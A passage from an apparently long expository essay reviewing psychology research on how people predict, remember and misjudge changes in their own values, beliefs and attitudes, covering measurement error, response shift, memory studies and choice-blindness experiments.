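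Passing influences such as mood distort predicted change less than measured change. A student who has just rated her extraversion at 60 will have that number in mind when she makes her forecast. If a good mood raised her first answer, it probably raised the second as well, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the error. The same is true when people recall their past selves right after rating their present selves. Measured change is the difference between ratings from two separate days, so it contains the errors of both. Even students with perfect foresight and perfect memories would therefore seem to predict and remember too little change.

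An objective test doesn't solve the problem. If a student knows the answers to half of all the questions that could come up in the quiz, her scores on two different sets of ten questions will differ by about 1.8 points on average. This difference comes from which questions are picked, even if she has learned and forgotten nothing.

One result from the student study suggests that measurement error matters in practice. The graduating seniors took two personality tests on the same dates, one with five items and the other the ten-item test from the 2013 studies. In a separate sample of 215 people, Molouki and colleagues found that scores two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.795 on the five-item test and 0.923 on the ten-item test. By the formula above, people who had not changed would appear to move by about 0.51 standard deviations on the shorter test and 0.31 on the longer one. The more reliable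 ten-item test was the only measure that did not show the general pattern of predicted and recalled change falling below actual change.

Error may not be the whole reason, because the two tests also differ in wording and answer scales, and the researchers called for a closer look at the discrepancy. But for the same people over the same four months, the shortfall depended on which questionnaire they filled in. That should lower confidence in the −0.72 and the −0.51, including the part that comes from values, which the students rated with one item each. Smallenbroek and colleagues combined the ten values into four broader ones to reduce such error.

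The MIDUS gap is small enough that measurement error could explain it. Suppose everyone's satisfaction truly changed by 0.82 points, the average change people predicted. Random error of about 0.6 points in each rating would raise the average measured change to 0.97. An error of that size is plausible for a single question on an eleven-point scale.

Random error can't explain the optimism, because positive and negative errors cancel in a signed average. It also probably didn't cause the gap between predicted and recalled change (−0.18), because people made each prediction or recollection in the same sitting as a rating of their present selves. But Ellenberg's objection applies to that gap, so the evidence that people expect too much improvement is stronger than the evidence that they expect too little change.

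### When the standard changes

People may also come to use a scale differently, which psychologists call response shift. The back-pain patient who lowered his rating after renal colic is an example. Unlike random error, response shift can push many people's answers in the same direction, in which case averaging does not remove it.

A change in how someone uses a rating scale can also make a good forecast look bad. Suppose Marta, at 34, rates the importance of security as 3 and correctly foresees that it will matter two points more to her at 44, so she predicts a 5. She then lives through a round of layoffs, after which she reserves high ratings for people who worry about security constantly. At 44 she gives herself a 4. Because her recorded ratings differ by only one point, a researcher would conclude that she had expected too much change. If she now rates her younger self by the new standard,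 she gives a 2. Her remembered change of two points is correct, though it differs from the recorded change.

If her standard had moved the other way, the forms would have exaggerated her change, and the change she predicted and the change she remembered would both have seemed too small. Graduating students, whose lives and social circles change within weeks, could well shift their standards in either direction. A gap between remembered and measured change therefore does not always mean that memory failed.

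A reviewer of the study by Wright and colleagues raised a related concern in a report that Communications Psychology (2026) published with the paper. People tend to give more socially desirable answers as they get older, so studies that rely only on self-reports have probably overestimated how much average personality differs with age. For example, a person who becomes more eager to appear conscientious would seem to have become more conscientious.

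Researchers can sometimes detect a shift of this kind statistically, by checking whether people with the same underlying preference give the same ratings on both dates. Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, ran this check on 204 people who had described their ideal partner at a Berlin speed-dating event in 2006 and again about 13 years later. The ratings only partly passed, which suggested that participants had read the scale slightly differently the second time. But the second questionnaire also asked specifically about a long-term partner, which the first had not, so the researchers could not tell whether the participants had changed or the difference came from the new instructions.

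### Newer evidence on values and preferences

Two student samples are weak evidence for conclusions about values, and most later studies have not measured both actual and perceived change. Smallenbroek and colleagues measured actual change over many years, while Foad and colleagues asked only about perceived change. The Berlin study did compare people's beliefs about their own change with the recorded change, but it examined what they wanted in a partner, which is narrower than a Schwartz value.

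Participants rated the importance of 58 characteristics, which the researchers grouped into eight broader preferences such as intelligence, humor and family orientation. The second time, they also said whether each preference had become more or less important to them. To help them remember, the researchers showed them the date of their first visit and a calendar of their homes, jobs and relationships since then. For seven of the eight preferences, about half or more of the participants reported no change.

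The correlation between the change people perceived and the change in their ratings averaged only 0.20. It was lowest, at 0.09, for intelligence and for a partner's status and resources. On average, people thought status had become less important to them, when their ratings of it had actually gone up. Random error will have weakened all of these correlations, so people may know somewhat more about their own changes than 0.20 suggests.

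They did best on family orientation, where the correlation was 0.45. Among those who had become parents or wanted to, the importance of a family-minded partner rose from 3.85 to 4.23 on a five-point scale. Among those without children or plans for any, it fell from 2.89 to 2.58. Having a child, or deciding against it, may give people outside evidence that their priorities have changed, which they don't have for a growing interest in a partner's income. But changes in family orientation also varied almost twice as much from person to person as the others did, and large changes are easier to distinguish from noise.

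A newer dataset comes close to the design needed for research on values. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected it for *HorizonBench*, to make simulated users change realistically in a test of AI assistants. Over 13 weeks, 160 people filled in seven surveys. Each time, they rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale and forecast their ratings for every remaining survey. More than half of the items concern matters close to values, such as risk, achievement and helping others at personal cost. Most participants were under 40 and worked in data annotation or AI training, so they are no more typical of the public than the students were.

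With seven rounds of ratings, researchers can separate random error from real change in a way they cannot with two. If people's answers only fluctuate at random, ratings twelve weeks apart will differ no more than ratings two weeks apart. A difference that grows with the interval is a sign of real change. Li and colleagues note that their data allow a direct test of whether the change people predict grows more slowly with the interval than the change they later report.

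Li and colleagues' estimate of how often experiences change preferences depends heavily on the threshold for change. Participants named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, before and after. Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, and 17.5% of experiences met this standard. With a threshold of one point, the figure would have been 69.6%. We can't tell from either figure how often the ratings would have moved without the experience. Ratings for planned experiences that never took place could supply that baseline, but the main estimate leaves them out.

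## Remembering what one used to believe

People rarely have a record of their earlier views, so to judge whether they have changed, they try to remember what they used to think. In 1973 the psychologists Goethals and Reckman tested how well students could recall their earlier opinions after someone had changed their minds.

In one study, high school students gave their opinions on several social issues, including whether school districts should bus children out of their neighborhoods to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, students who agreed about busing met in small groups to discuss it. Each group included a confederate, someone working for the researchers while posing as a participant, who argued strongly for the opposite view. In *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean reports that the confederates persuaded students on both sides. Students who had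 opposed busing then remembered having been much more favorable to it than they had been, and students who had favored it remembered having been against it. They also denied that the discussion had changed their views significantly and said that, if anything, it had confirmed what they already thought.

Students in a control group, who took no part in the discussions, recalled their opinions correctly. Dean concludes that forgetting had nothing to do with the errors. That doesn't follow, because the control students had probably not changed their minds and could have answered correctly by reporting their present opinion. Students in both groups may have forgotten what they said two weeks earlier, and only those whose opinions had changed would have got it wrong.

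In 1970 Bem and McConnell found a similar error in people who persuaded themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes their experiment, in which people wrote an essay arguing against their own position. People who believe they chose freely to write such an essay typically move toward the position they defended. When Bem and McConnell asked the participants what their attitude had been a week earlier, they said it had been the same as now, although it had changed substantially. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people can know their new opinion without having experienced a change of mind.

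### Working back from the present

Michael Ross's 1989 account explains these errors without assuming that anyone is lying or protecting their pride. It introduced the idea of an implicit theory of change, like the one Marta used to infer her old ratings from her new ones. Ross applied this idea to the busing experiment, as Wolfe and Williams report in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018). He proposed that the students held a theory of stability, meaning that they assumed such opinions last and so inferred from their present opinions that they had held the same views two weeks earlier.

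This is usually sensible, since most opinions last two weeks. It fails when something changes the opinion but not the theory. People don't expect a half-hour discussion with classmates to reverse their politics.

At other times, people do expect to have changed. *From Primary to Presidency* (Grady, Ditto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who has just finished a self-improvement program and so is more inclined to remember having been different. The same reasoning that kept the busing students from noticing a real change can then lead people to remember one that never happened.

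Both errors follow from one formula. As before, let *p* be a person's present rating and *d* the change she believes has occurred, so that the past she infers is *p* − *d*. Let *q* be her true earlier rating, and suppose that her recollection is part memory and part inference, with memory having a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The change she thinks she has undergone is then

*w*(*p* − *q*) + (1 − *w*)*d*.

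If she believes that nothing has changed, *d* is 0 and she notices only the fraction *w* of the real change. If she believes that she changed more than she did, she will remember more change than occurred. Suppose a man rates his patience as 6 both before and after a meditation course, but believes that the course raised it by two points. If *w* is 0.25, he will recall having started at 4.5 and credit the course with an improvement of 1.5 points.

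People sometimes report changes of mind that their ratings don't show. In studies of attitude polarization, participants read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue and then say whether their own view has become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams note that participants often say it has, but that their ratings from before and after the reading tend not to show the shift.

### Students who read the other side

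The busing experiment concerned an attitude, which includes how a person feels about something or wants it to be. Wolfe and Williams studied beliefs, meaning judgments about whether a statement is true. They chose the statement that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child because psychology undergraduates disagree about it, know little about the research and mostly have no children, so some might change their minds.

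Students rated the statement in an online survey during the first two weeks of a semester, on a scale from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"). The researchers invited only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. In the first experiment, 128 students came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later and read a text of about 1,900 words on the scientific evidence. The text, assigned at random, argued either that spanking works or that it doesn't, so about half the students read a case against their own belief.

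After a break and some tests of their memory of the text, the students rated the statement again on a sheet of paper. The experimenter took the sheet away and gave them another, on which they circled the number that was "the same as your answer at the beginning of the semester".

In a replication, 117 students read a printed text and could take notes on it, as they would when studying for an exam. The table reverses the scores of students who believed in spanking, so a low number always means a firm initial belief and a rise means movement toward the other side. The last column shows the change students noticed, which is the difference between their answer after reading and the first answer they recalled.

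| Experiment and text | First answer | Answer after reading | Recalled first answer | Actual change | Registered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| First, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Replication, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| Replication, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

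In both experiments, students who read an opposing text reported about a quarter of the change in their belief. If they assumed that they hadn't changed, the formula above gives memory a weight of 0.25. But they could also have remembered nothing and guessed that a persuasive text had moved them by about half a point. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

To gauge how carefully students read, the researchers measured how they adjusted their reading speed to the arguments, whether they recognized sentences from the text, and how many questions about it they could answer or how much of its evidence they could list. None of these measures predicted how accurately students recalled their earlier belief, so even those who learned the evidence could fail to notice that it had changed their minds.

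### How much was regression to the mean

Some of the 1.79 points would probably have appeared even if the students had read nothing. Some people with more moderate views will have happened to circle an extreme answer such as a 2 that day, and they will tend to answer closer to the middle next time. This is regression to the mean, and choosing participants for their extreme answers makes it larger.

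The experiments had no group that read no text, which would have shown the size of the regression to the mean. The students who read an agreeing text provide a rough substitute. Nothing in their text should have made them more moderate, yet they moved 0.42 points toward the middle in the first experiment and 0.32 in the replication. By this estimate, regression accounts for about a fifth to a quarter of the movement among students who read an opposing text. It would account for more if the agreeing texts strengthened their readers' beliefs and so hid some of the regression.

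Regression to the mean also affects recollections. If a student whose real position was 3 circled a 2 and later recalls a 3, she is wrong about her answer but right about what she believed.

Comparing the two groups removes most of this problem, because Wolfe and Williams selected everyone by the same rule and assigned the texts at random. In the first experiment, the beliefs of students who read an opposing text shifted by 1.37 points more than those of students who read an agreeing one, and their recollections of their original beliefs shifted by 0.93 points more. They therefore noticed about a third of the change that the opposing text caused, instead of a quarter. In the replication, the differences were 1.42 and 0.88 points, so students noticed 38% of the change. Regression makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was but doesn't explain it.

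The topic may matter more. Some students may never have considered whether spanking works until they took the survey, and may have made up an answer on the spot. Wolfe and Williams acknowledge that such a belief would leave only a weak memory. A parent who had argued about spanking for years would have much more to remember.

They also suggest that the students' recollections leaned toward their new belief because it was fresh in their minds, which could happen without any theory of stability. The students had written down their new belief moments before recalling the old one, so they might have used the first number as a starting point for the second. In a later study, however, reversing the order of the two questions for some people made no difference to either answer.

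### Candidates who became nominees

American presidential elections reliably change many people's feelings about politicians, since voters who opposed a candidate in the spring may have to support that candidate in the fall. Grady and colleagues surveyed 602 Americans in May 2016, when the parties were still choosing their nominees. They surveyed 414 of them again just before the November election and 329 in January 2017. Each time, people rated Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton, Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders from 0 (completely unfavorable) to 100 (completely favorable). In the later surveys, they also recalled their previous ratings.

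Among Democrats who had preferred someone other than Clinton, her average rating rose from 42 in May to 51 in the fall. They recalled having given her 47, so they noticed a little over 40% of the change. After Trump's victory, Republicans who had originally preferred another candidate rated him nine or ten points higher than before but remembered a rise of only about two points, though fewer people answered the January survey.

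The researchers also estimated how strongly each person's recollection depended on their original and present ratings. For the first recall, the standardized coefficients were 0.37 for the original rating and 0.58 for the present rating, so people's current feelings were a better predictor of their recollections than the feelings they were trying to recall. The coefficients for the second recall were almost the same, at 0.38 and 0.59.

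These coefficients probably exaggerate the influence of the present, because people gave their present and recalled ratings in the same survey, where a passing mood would have affected both. The group averages have less of this problem because individual moods mostly cancel out.

People who relied on their current feelings to recall their past ones were largely unaware of it. Those more confident in their memory of May relied more on their present feelings. In January, the researchers explained how current attitudes can distort memory and asked participants whether this might have happened to them. Only 24% of 326 people acknowledged that it might have. That figure may be too low, because the researchers counted people who didn't mention memory as having denied it. Those who admitted the possibility showed less bias in the first recall but not in the second.

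People remembered which side they had been on much better than how strongly they had felt. In the fall, about 90% of the Democrats correctly recalled whether Clinton had been their choice in May, and they were no more likely to falsely remember supporting her than to forget that they had. People tell their friends which candidate they back, and perhaps vote or donate accordingly. They have no such reminders of a rating of 42 out of 100, so they have little reason to doubt a later impression that it was 47.

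### The pandemic as people remember it

*Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) covers longer intervals. In late 2022, the researchers asked 1,644 German adults to recall answers they had given in 2020 or early 2021 about their risk of infection, their trust in government and science, how often they wore masks and how satisfied they were with life. Their recollections again depended strongly on their present views.

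Vaccinated people overestimated how likely they had once thought infection was. On a seven-point scale, they recalled an average rating of 4.30, but their original average was 3.68. The error was larger among those who identified more strongly with being vaccinated. Unvaccinated people who identified strongly with their choice tended to underestimate their earlier ratings.

Sprengholz and colleagues attribute this to motivation, since both groups had reason to remember a past that justified what they did. They tested the idea by giving people a reason to be accurate. In one experiment with 3,105 Germans and Austrians, some participants learned that accurate recall would improve their chances in a €100 lottery, and others read about how common such errors are. Neither measure significantly improved recall, although the researchers could not rule out small effects. In another experiment, half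 of the 906 vaccinated German participants could each win €25, with better odds the closer they came to their earlier answer. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

As a check, the researchers asked everyone in the €25 experiment to recall the time of day at which they had filled in the old survey, which nobody has a motive to distort. The offer of money had no statistically significant effect on those recollections, and the researchers took this as evidence that the other errors were motivated. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because money raised the influence of the true past answer by similar amounts, 0.08 across the pandemic questions and 0.09 for the time of day. Only the pandemic estimate was significant, but it drew on 5,360 answers, compared with about 900 for the time of day.

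Ross's account can also explain why vaccinated and unvaccinated people erred in opposite directions. A woman who knows she was vaccinated may infer that she must have been worried about infection. She would make this inference whether or not it flattered her. Motivation may well add to the error, but these experiments don't separate its effect from that of inference.

### Remembering a forecast after the result

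In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections*, Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions within one group. A week before the 2024 American election, 243 people predicted who would win, how fair the election would be and how they would feel about the outcome. About a week after the election, they tried to recall those predictions.

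After Trump won, his voters rated the election's fairness 2.14 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had predicted. They recalled their prediction as 0.64 points higher than it was, so they noticed about 70% of the change. They noticed a much larger share than the students in the spanking study did, perhaps because only two weeks had passed and everyone knew something important had happened in between.

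Harris voters rated the election as 0.63 points less fair than they had predicted. Boeltzig and colleagues write in their abstract that these voters also remembered predicting a less fair election than they actually had, as would happen if their present opinion had pulled their memory toward it. But the average shift they report is 0.18 points in the opposite direction, toward a fairer election. If that small shift is real, Harris voters slightly overestimated how much their opinion of the election's fairness had fallen.

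After Trump won, people remembered their predictions as leaning more toward Harris than they had. On a scale from 1 (definitely Harris) to 7 (definitely Trump), the average prediction before the election was 4.03, almost exactly undecided. The average prediction people recalled afterwards was 3.60, slightly on Harris's side. This is the reverse of hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome remember having thought it more likely than they did. Grady and colleagues cite a study in which people showed ordinary hindsight bias about the winner of the 1984 election.

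Harris voters also remembered expecting to feel better about the outcome than they had actually predicted. Boeltzig and colleagues suggest that voters were explaining their present emotions to themselves. A disappointed voter who asks herself why she feels so bad may conclude that she had high hopes. In the formula, her feelings lead her to assume a large *d*, so she remembers a bigger reversal than she went through.

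### People who do remember

People may still remember some of their earlier answers. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) asked 3,809 participants in the German Internet Panel, a long-running survey of a random sample of the population, to repeat answers about the environment that they had given four months earlier on an eleven-point scale. For each of two questions, respondents first said whether they remembered their answer, then repeated it or gave their best guess.

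Respondents claimed to remember their earlier answer in 31% of cases, and 34% of those recollections were exactly right. When they said they did not remember, 27% of their guesses were exactly right, because they were lucky or held the same opinion as before. Rettig and Struminskaya treat the seven-percentage-point difference as a sign of real memory. Seven percent of the 31% is about 2% of all answers, so after four months few correct answers depended on remembering the number itself. The gap shrank to 2.5 points after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how certain respondents felt.

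Memory seemed to help most with beliefs, where 34% of claimed recollections were right, compared with 23% of guesses. People also recalled beliefs and attitudes better when their original answer had been at one end of the scale. The students in the spanking study had all started with fairly extreme beliefs, so by this pattern they should have remembered them relatively well.

People who claimed to remember what they used to believe were slightly more likely than those who guessed to be wrong by five points or more. This misplaced confidence matters when a researcher shows people a false record of their own answers, as in the choice blindness experiments.

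The panel results don't conflict with the election and vaccination studies. Rettig and Struminskaya didn't ask for respondents' current opinions alongside their recollections, so one can't tell from their data whether the errors were biased toward current opinions. Most incorrect recollections were close to the original answers, as one would expect if people reported their current opinion and it had changed little in four months. The bias is clearer over longer periods. Rettig and Struminskaya cite a 2009 study in which people recalled their attitudes after more than ten years, and those who had become more favorable toward homosexuality tended to report falsely that they had been more favorable all along.

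### Knowing that one has changed

Quoidbach and colleagues argued in 2013 that people are roughly right about how much they have changed and mainly misjudge how much they will change. These memory experiments seem to contradict that claim, but the 2013 evidence concerned only the average amount of change. People can estimate that amount correctly and still misremember what they used to think.

Suppose memory fades completely over ten years, so *w* is 0. The change people report is then just *d*, the change they believe a decade brings. Most adults have seen friends and relatives change over ten years, and their sense of how much may be roughly correct. If so, the average reported change will equal the average real change, even though nobody remembers anything. But over a few weeks, people expect an opinion to stay the same, so *d* is close to 0 and almost any real change will be larger than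 the one they report.

Marta could therefore correctly say at 44 that she has changed a lot, while insisting that she was always careful about money and safety. She might think she had mainly become kinder and less conventional, when mostly she had grown more concerned about security. People in the Berlin speed-dating study were also poor at telling how their particular preferences had changed.

People can also misremember a past level but correctly remember the direction in which it changed. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a study of people working from home, gives the example of someone who rated their productivity as 8 out of 10 in June but later, when their current rating is 6.5, recalls the June rating as 6. They may still remember correctly that their productivity fell by a point between March and June if they misremember both months by the same amount.

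People's general sense of whether they have changed can also be wrong. The busing students said that the discussion had not changed their position, although it had reversed it, and readers in the polarization studies reported changes that their ratings did not show. Both groups seem to have judged by whether they thought such an experience ought to change a person.

Most of these findings concern something narrower than values. Opinions about busing and presidential candidates are attitudes, views on the effectiveness of spanking and the risk of infection are beliefs, and satisfaction with life is closer to a feeling. One longitudinal study, by Molouki and colleagues, did ask students to recall their values. The students remembered less change than the researchers measured, though random error may account for much of the difference.

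People might recall their past values better or worse than their past opinions. A person who cared about achievement at 30 can look back at the hours she worked, which is more evidence than most people have about an old opinion on spanking. But Grady and colleagues note that people tend to expect their personal attributes to be stable, and values seem among the most personal. People would then miss the changes that weren't marked by an event such as a divorce, the birth of a child or a move to a new country. Value drift is gradual by definition, so it will often happen without such an event.

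## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

People often misstate their reasons for a choice they made moments earlier, and in some experiments they fail to notice that someone has replaced the choice with the opposite one.

The best-known early evidence that people misstate their reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article. Interviewers pretending to run a consumer survey asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident while trying unsuccessfully to influence people's choices with the smell of the garments.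 They suggested that shoppers like to look at everything before deciding, which favors whatever they see last.

The shoppers were confabulating, which means giving a sincere explanation that is not grounded in what happened. Their answers were also post-hoc rationalizations, or reasons that people produce after a choice and present as its cause. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

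Some of those students may have been right. If 10% would have given the expected answer without any cue, the word pairs made no difference for about half of those who gave it, and the experiment can't show which half. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects more broadly that critics of introspection have confused the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing that their position had influenced the comparison.

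In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that psychologists constantly cited the 1977 article but nobody had built a research program on it. They offered choice blindness as the remedy. If a researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for another, and she then explains why she chose the substitute, her explanation can't give the true cause because she never made that choice.

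### The wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three rounds, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. When participants chose a face, he slid them the card hidden behind it. They picked up a picture of the woman they had just rejected and had to explain right away why they had chosen her.

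Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and the researchers excluded them. The other 118 noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. They noticed more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. But even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. After the experiment, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions, explained the trick and let people pick out photographs they thought had been switched. Including all the swaps people then claimed to have noticed, the total was at most 26%.

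Detection rates vary in later studies. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 people noticed about 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, counting those they reported afterwards.

Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for the wrong face and the reasons they gave for faces they had chosen. Some reasons mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a person who had chosen a blonde woman might say he preferred her dark hair. Others must have described the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled.

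Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reports need defending. The similarity between explanations for swapped and unswapped faces only weakly supports that idea. True and invented reasons can sound alike, so a confident, detailed answer may still be inaccurate, but it doesn't follow that people always invent their reasons. The explanations also averaged only 38 characters for swapped faces and 33 for the others, short enough for a person to produce by glancing at the picture in her hand.

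Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked participants who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice secret swaps in a hypothetical experiment. Of those who had noticed none of the actual swaps, 84% believed they would. This resembles the busing students' confidence that a discussion had not changed their minds. People who assume they would notice a switch will take noticing nothing as evidence that nothing was switched.

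### Reversed moral opinions

A preference between two strangers' faces is far from a value, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They gave 160 people in a park a clipboard with 12 statements to rate from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half the participants rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email, the violence in the conflict between Israel and Hamas, and sheltering immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave.

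The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper carrying some of the statements over the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed on the page, so a person who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

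Participants then read three of their answers aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explained them. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter summed up each position by asking, for example, "so you do agree that...?" People noticed about a third of the reversed principles and just under half of the reversed issues while reading them. Afterwards, they claimed to have sensed something wrong with roughly another tenth of the principles, but with very few of the issues. 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversal as their own opinion, and many of them made coherent arguments for it.

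Some of these opinions were strong. The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 steps out of a possible eight. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others. Those who called themselves politically active noticed reversals more often on current issues than on abstract principles.

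This experiment comes closer to testing values than the one with faces, for two reasons. Participants probably already had some view on the issues, because Swedish media were debating them at the time, whereas nobody had seen the faces before. The principles also apply across many situations and set priorities between things people care about, much as Schwartz's values do. If someone ranks welfare above personal integrity, that partly indicates how she would judge health registers and security cameras as well as email.

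But an abstract principle is easier to misread or reinterpret than a picture. Someone might see merit both in the claim that morality should be the same everywhere and in the claim that it should vary between cultures, and might have agreed with both if she had rated them separately. Accepting the reversal would then reveal an ambivalence she already had. Ambivalence less convincingly explains why people also missed about half of the reversals on current issues, where a reversal might change the judgment of an action from morally defensible to morally reprehensible.

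### False feedback that moved political attitudes

The moral survey ended with an explanation of the trick, so it could not show whether people kept the opinions they had defended. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018) by waiting a week before telling participants about the deception. They ran the experiment twice at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 people and then with 232, most in their early twenties.

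Participants used a tablet to rate 12 political statements about health care, education and the environment, including a proposal to move schools from local to national control. They marked each answer on a line from 0 ("completely disagree") to 100 ("completely agree") and said how confident they were. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these to the other side of the midpoint, so that agreement appeared as disagreement, or the reverse.

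Everyone read the statements aloud and said where their mark was and what it meant. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also had to explain why they held each view, and the experimenter didn't argue or help. Participants could press a button on the screen to change any answer they thought was wrong, and in both experiments they corrected about half of the altered answers. They were more likely to correct answers they had felt sure about. In the second experiment, people who did well on a short test of analytical thinking also made more corrections, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

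A few minutes later, and again about a week later, participants rated the same statements on paper, mixed with new ones. The table shows how far their answers had moved from their original position toward the false one, calculated from the researchers' model of both experiments combined.

| What the participant did with the altered answer | Shift after a few minutes | Shift after a week |
|---|---|---|
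| Corrected it, without having to give reasons | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Corrected it, in the group giving reasons | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Accepted it, without having to give reasons | 19.6 points | 10.5 points |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 points | 20.2 points |

Within minutes, participants' new ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original ones for around 70% of the altered answers they had accepted. After a week, this was still true of 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers that the software had left alone.

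Part of that difference would have appeared without any deception. People tended to accept alterations to opinions they held weakly, and weak opinions are more likely to cross the midpoint by chance. Comparing altered with unaltered answers avoids this problem, because the researchers chose at random which answers to alter. After a week, the altered answers had moved about 5 points more than the unaltered ones in the first experiment and about 7 more in the second. These averages include the half of the altered answers that participants had corrected. If correcting an answer removed the effect entirely, the accepted answers moved by an average of about 9 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Strandberg and colleagues mention a well-known study in which volunteers talked with people on their doorsteps and moved their attitudes toward transgender people by around 10 points out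 of 100, though those conversations were longer.

The evidence that giving reasons increased the shift is weaker. On the altered answers they accepted, people who gave reasons shifted about 50% further within minutes than those who did not, and almost twice as far after a week. But people asked for reasons also corrected more of the altered answers, about 55% compared with 45%. Having to explain an answer may have alerted some of them to the alteration, so those who still accepted it may have been easier to persuade. When the researchers counted all altered answers, corrected or not, the difference in shift between the two groups was only about 3 points and not statistically significant.

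This selection probably doesn't account for the whole effect. Suppose the extra people who would have corrected their answers if asked for reasons did not shift at all when they only acknowledged them. Leaving them out would raise the average shift in the group that gave no reasons from 19.6 points to about 24, still below the 30.3 points in the group that gave reasons. Giving reasons therefore probably strengthens a false belief about oneself, though by an uncertain amount.

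In the second experiment, the researchers also timed the explanations, which lasted 93 seconds on average. Talking longer was not associated with a larger shift toward the altered answer among people who accepted it, but was associated with a slightly larger shift among those who eventually corrected it. The researchers had the impression that these people often began to argue for the altered answer and then backtracked. If so, arguing for a position may shift someone's view slightly even when they abandon the argument.

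Swapped faces can change preferences too. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report that people liked a rejected option more within seconds of receiving it as their choice. According to Strandberg and colleagues, however, that study found no effect a week later. People may have more reason to remember a political position, or repeat it to themselves, than a preference for a stranger's face.

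### How a false record can change someone

Strandberg and colleagues explain the shift through self-perception: people often learn what they think by observing what they say and do, much as they would judge someone else. A person who sees her own answer opposing national control of schools may conclude that she opposes it. When she fills in the next form, she draws on that belief and on whatever she remembers of her original view.

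Let *q* be her original rating, *f* the false one, and *v* the weight she gives the false record, between 0 and 1. Her new rating is then

*q* + *v*(*f* − *q*).

A researcher showed Marta a doctored form on which her rating for security was 2 instead of 6. If she gives the form and her own memory equal weight, her next rating will be 6 + 0.5 × (2 − 6) = 4. She will report caring less about security even though nothing in her life has made it less important to her.

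In the political experiments, a typical alteration moved an answer by about 50 points. The shifts of 20 and 30 points within minutes therefore correspond to weights of about 0.4 for people who only acknowledged the false answer and 0.6 for those who gave reasons. A week later, the weights had fallen to about 0.2 and 0.4. These estimates are rough, and probably a little low because the answers people accepted were less extreme to begin with.

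The students in the busing and spanking studies may have inferred their past opinions from their present ones. The same assumption, that opinions are stable, also lets people infer a present opinion from a record of a past one. This is sensible when the record is accurate, and a form that someone filled in five minutes ago usually shows what she thinks. Strandberg and colleagues stress that they don't regard their participants as irrational.

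Once someone has adopted the new opinion, their memory may support it. In a study by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom, people often later remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Marta could rate security a 4 and remember having rated it low before. Her memory and her present opinion would then roughly agree with the doctored form, and only the original form would show that anything had changed.

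### Whether people noticed and said nothing

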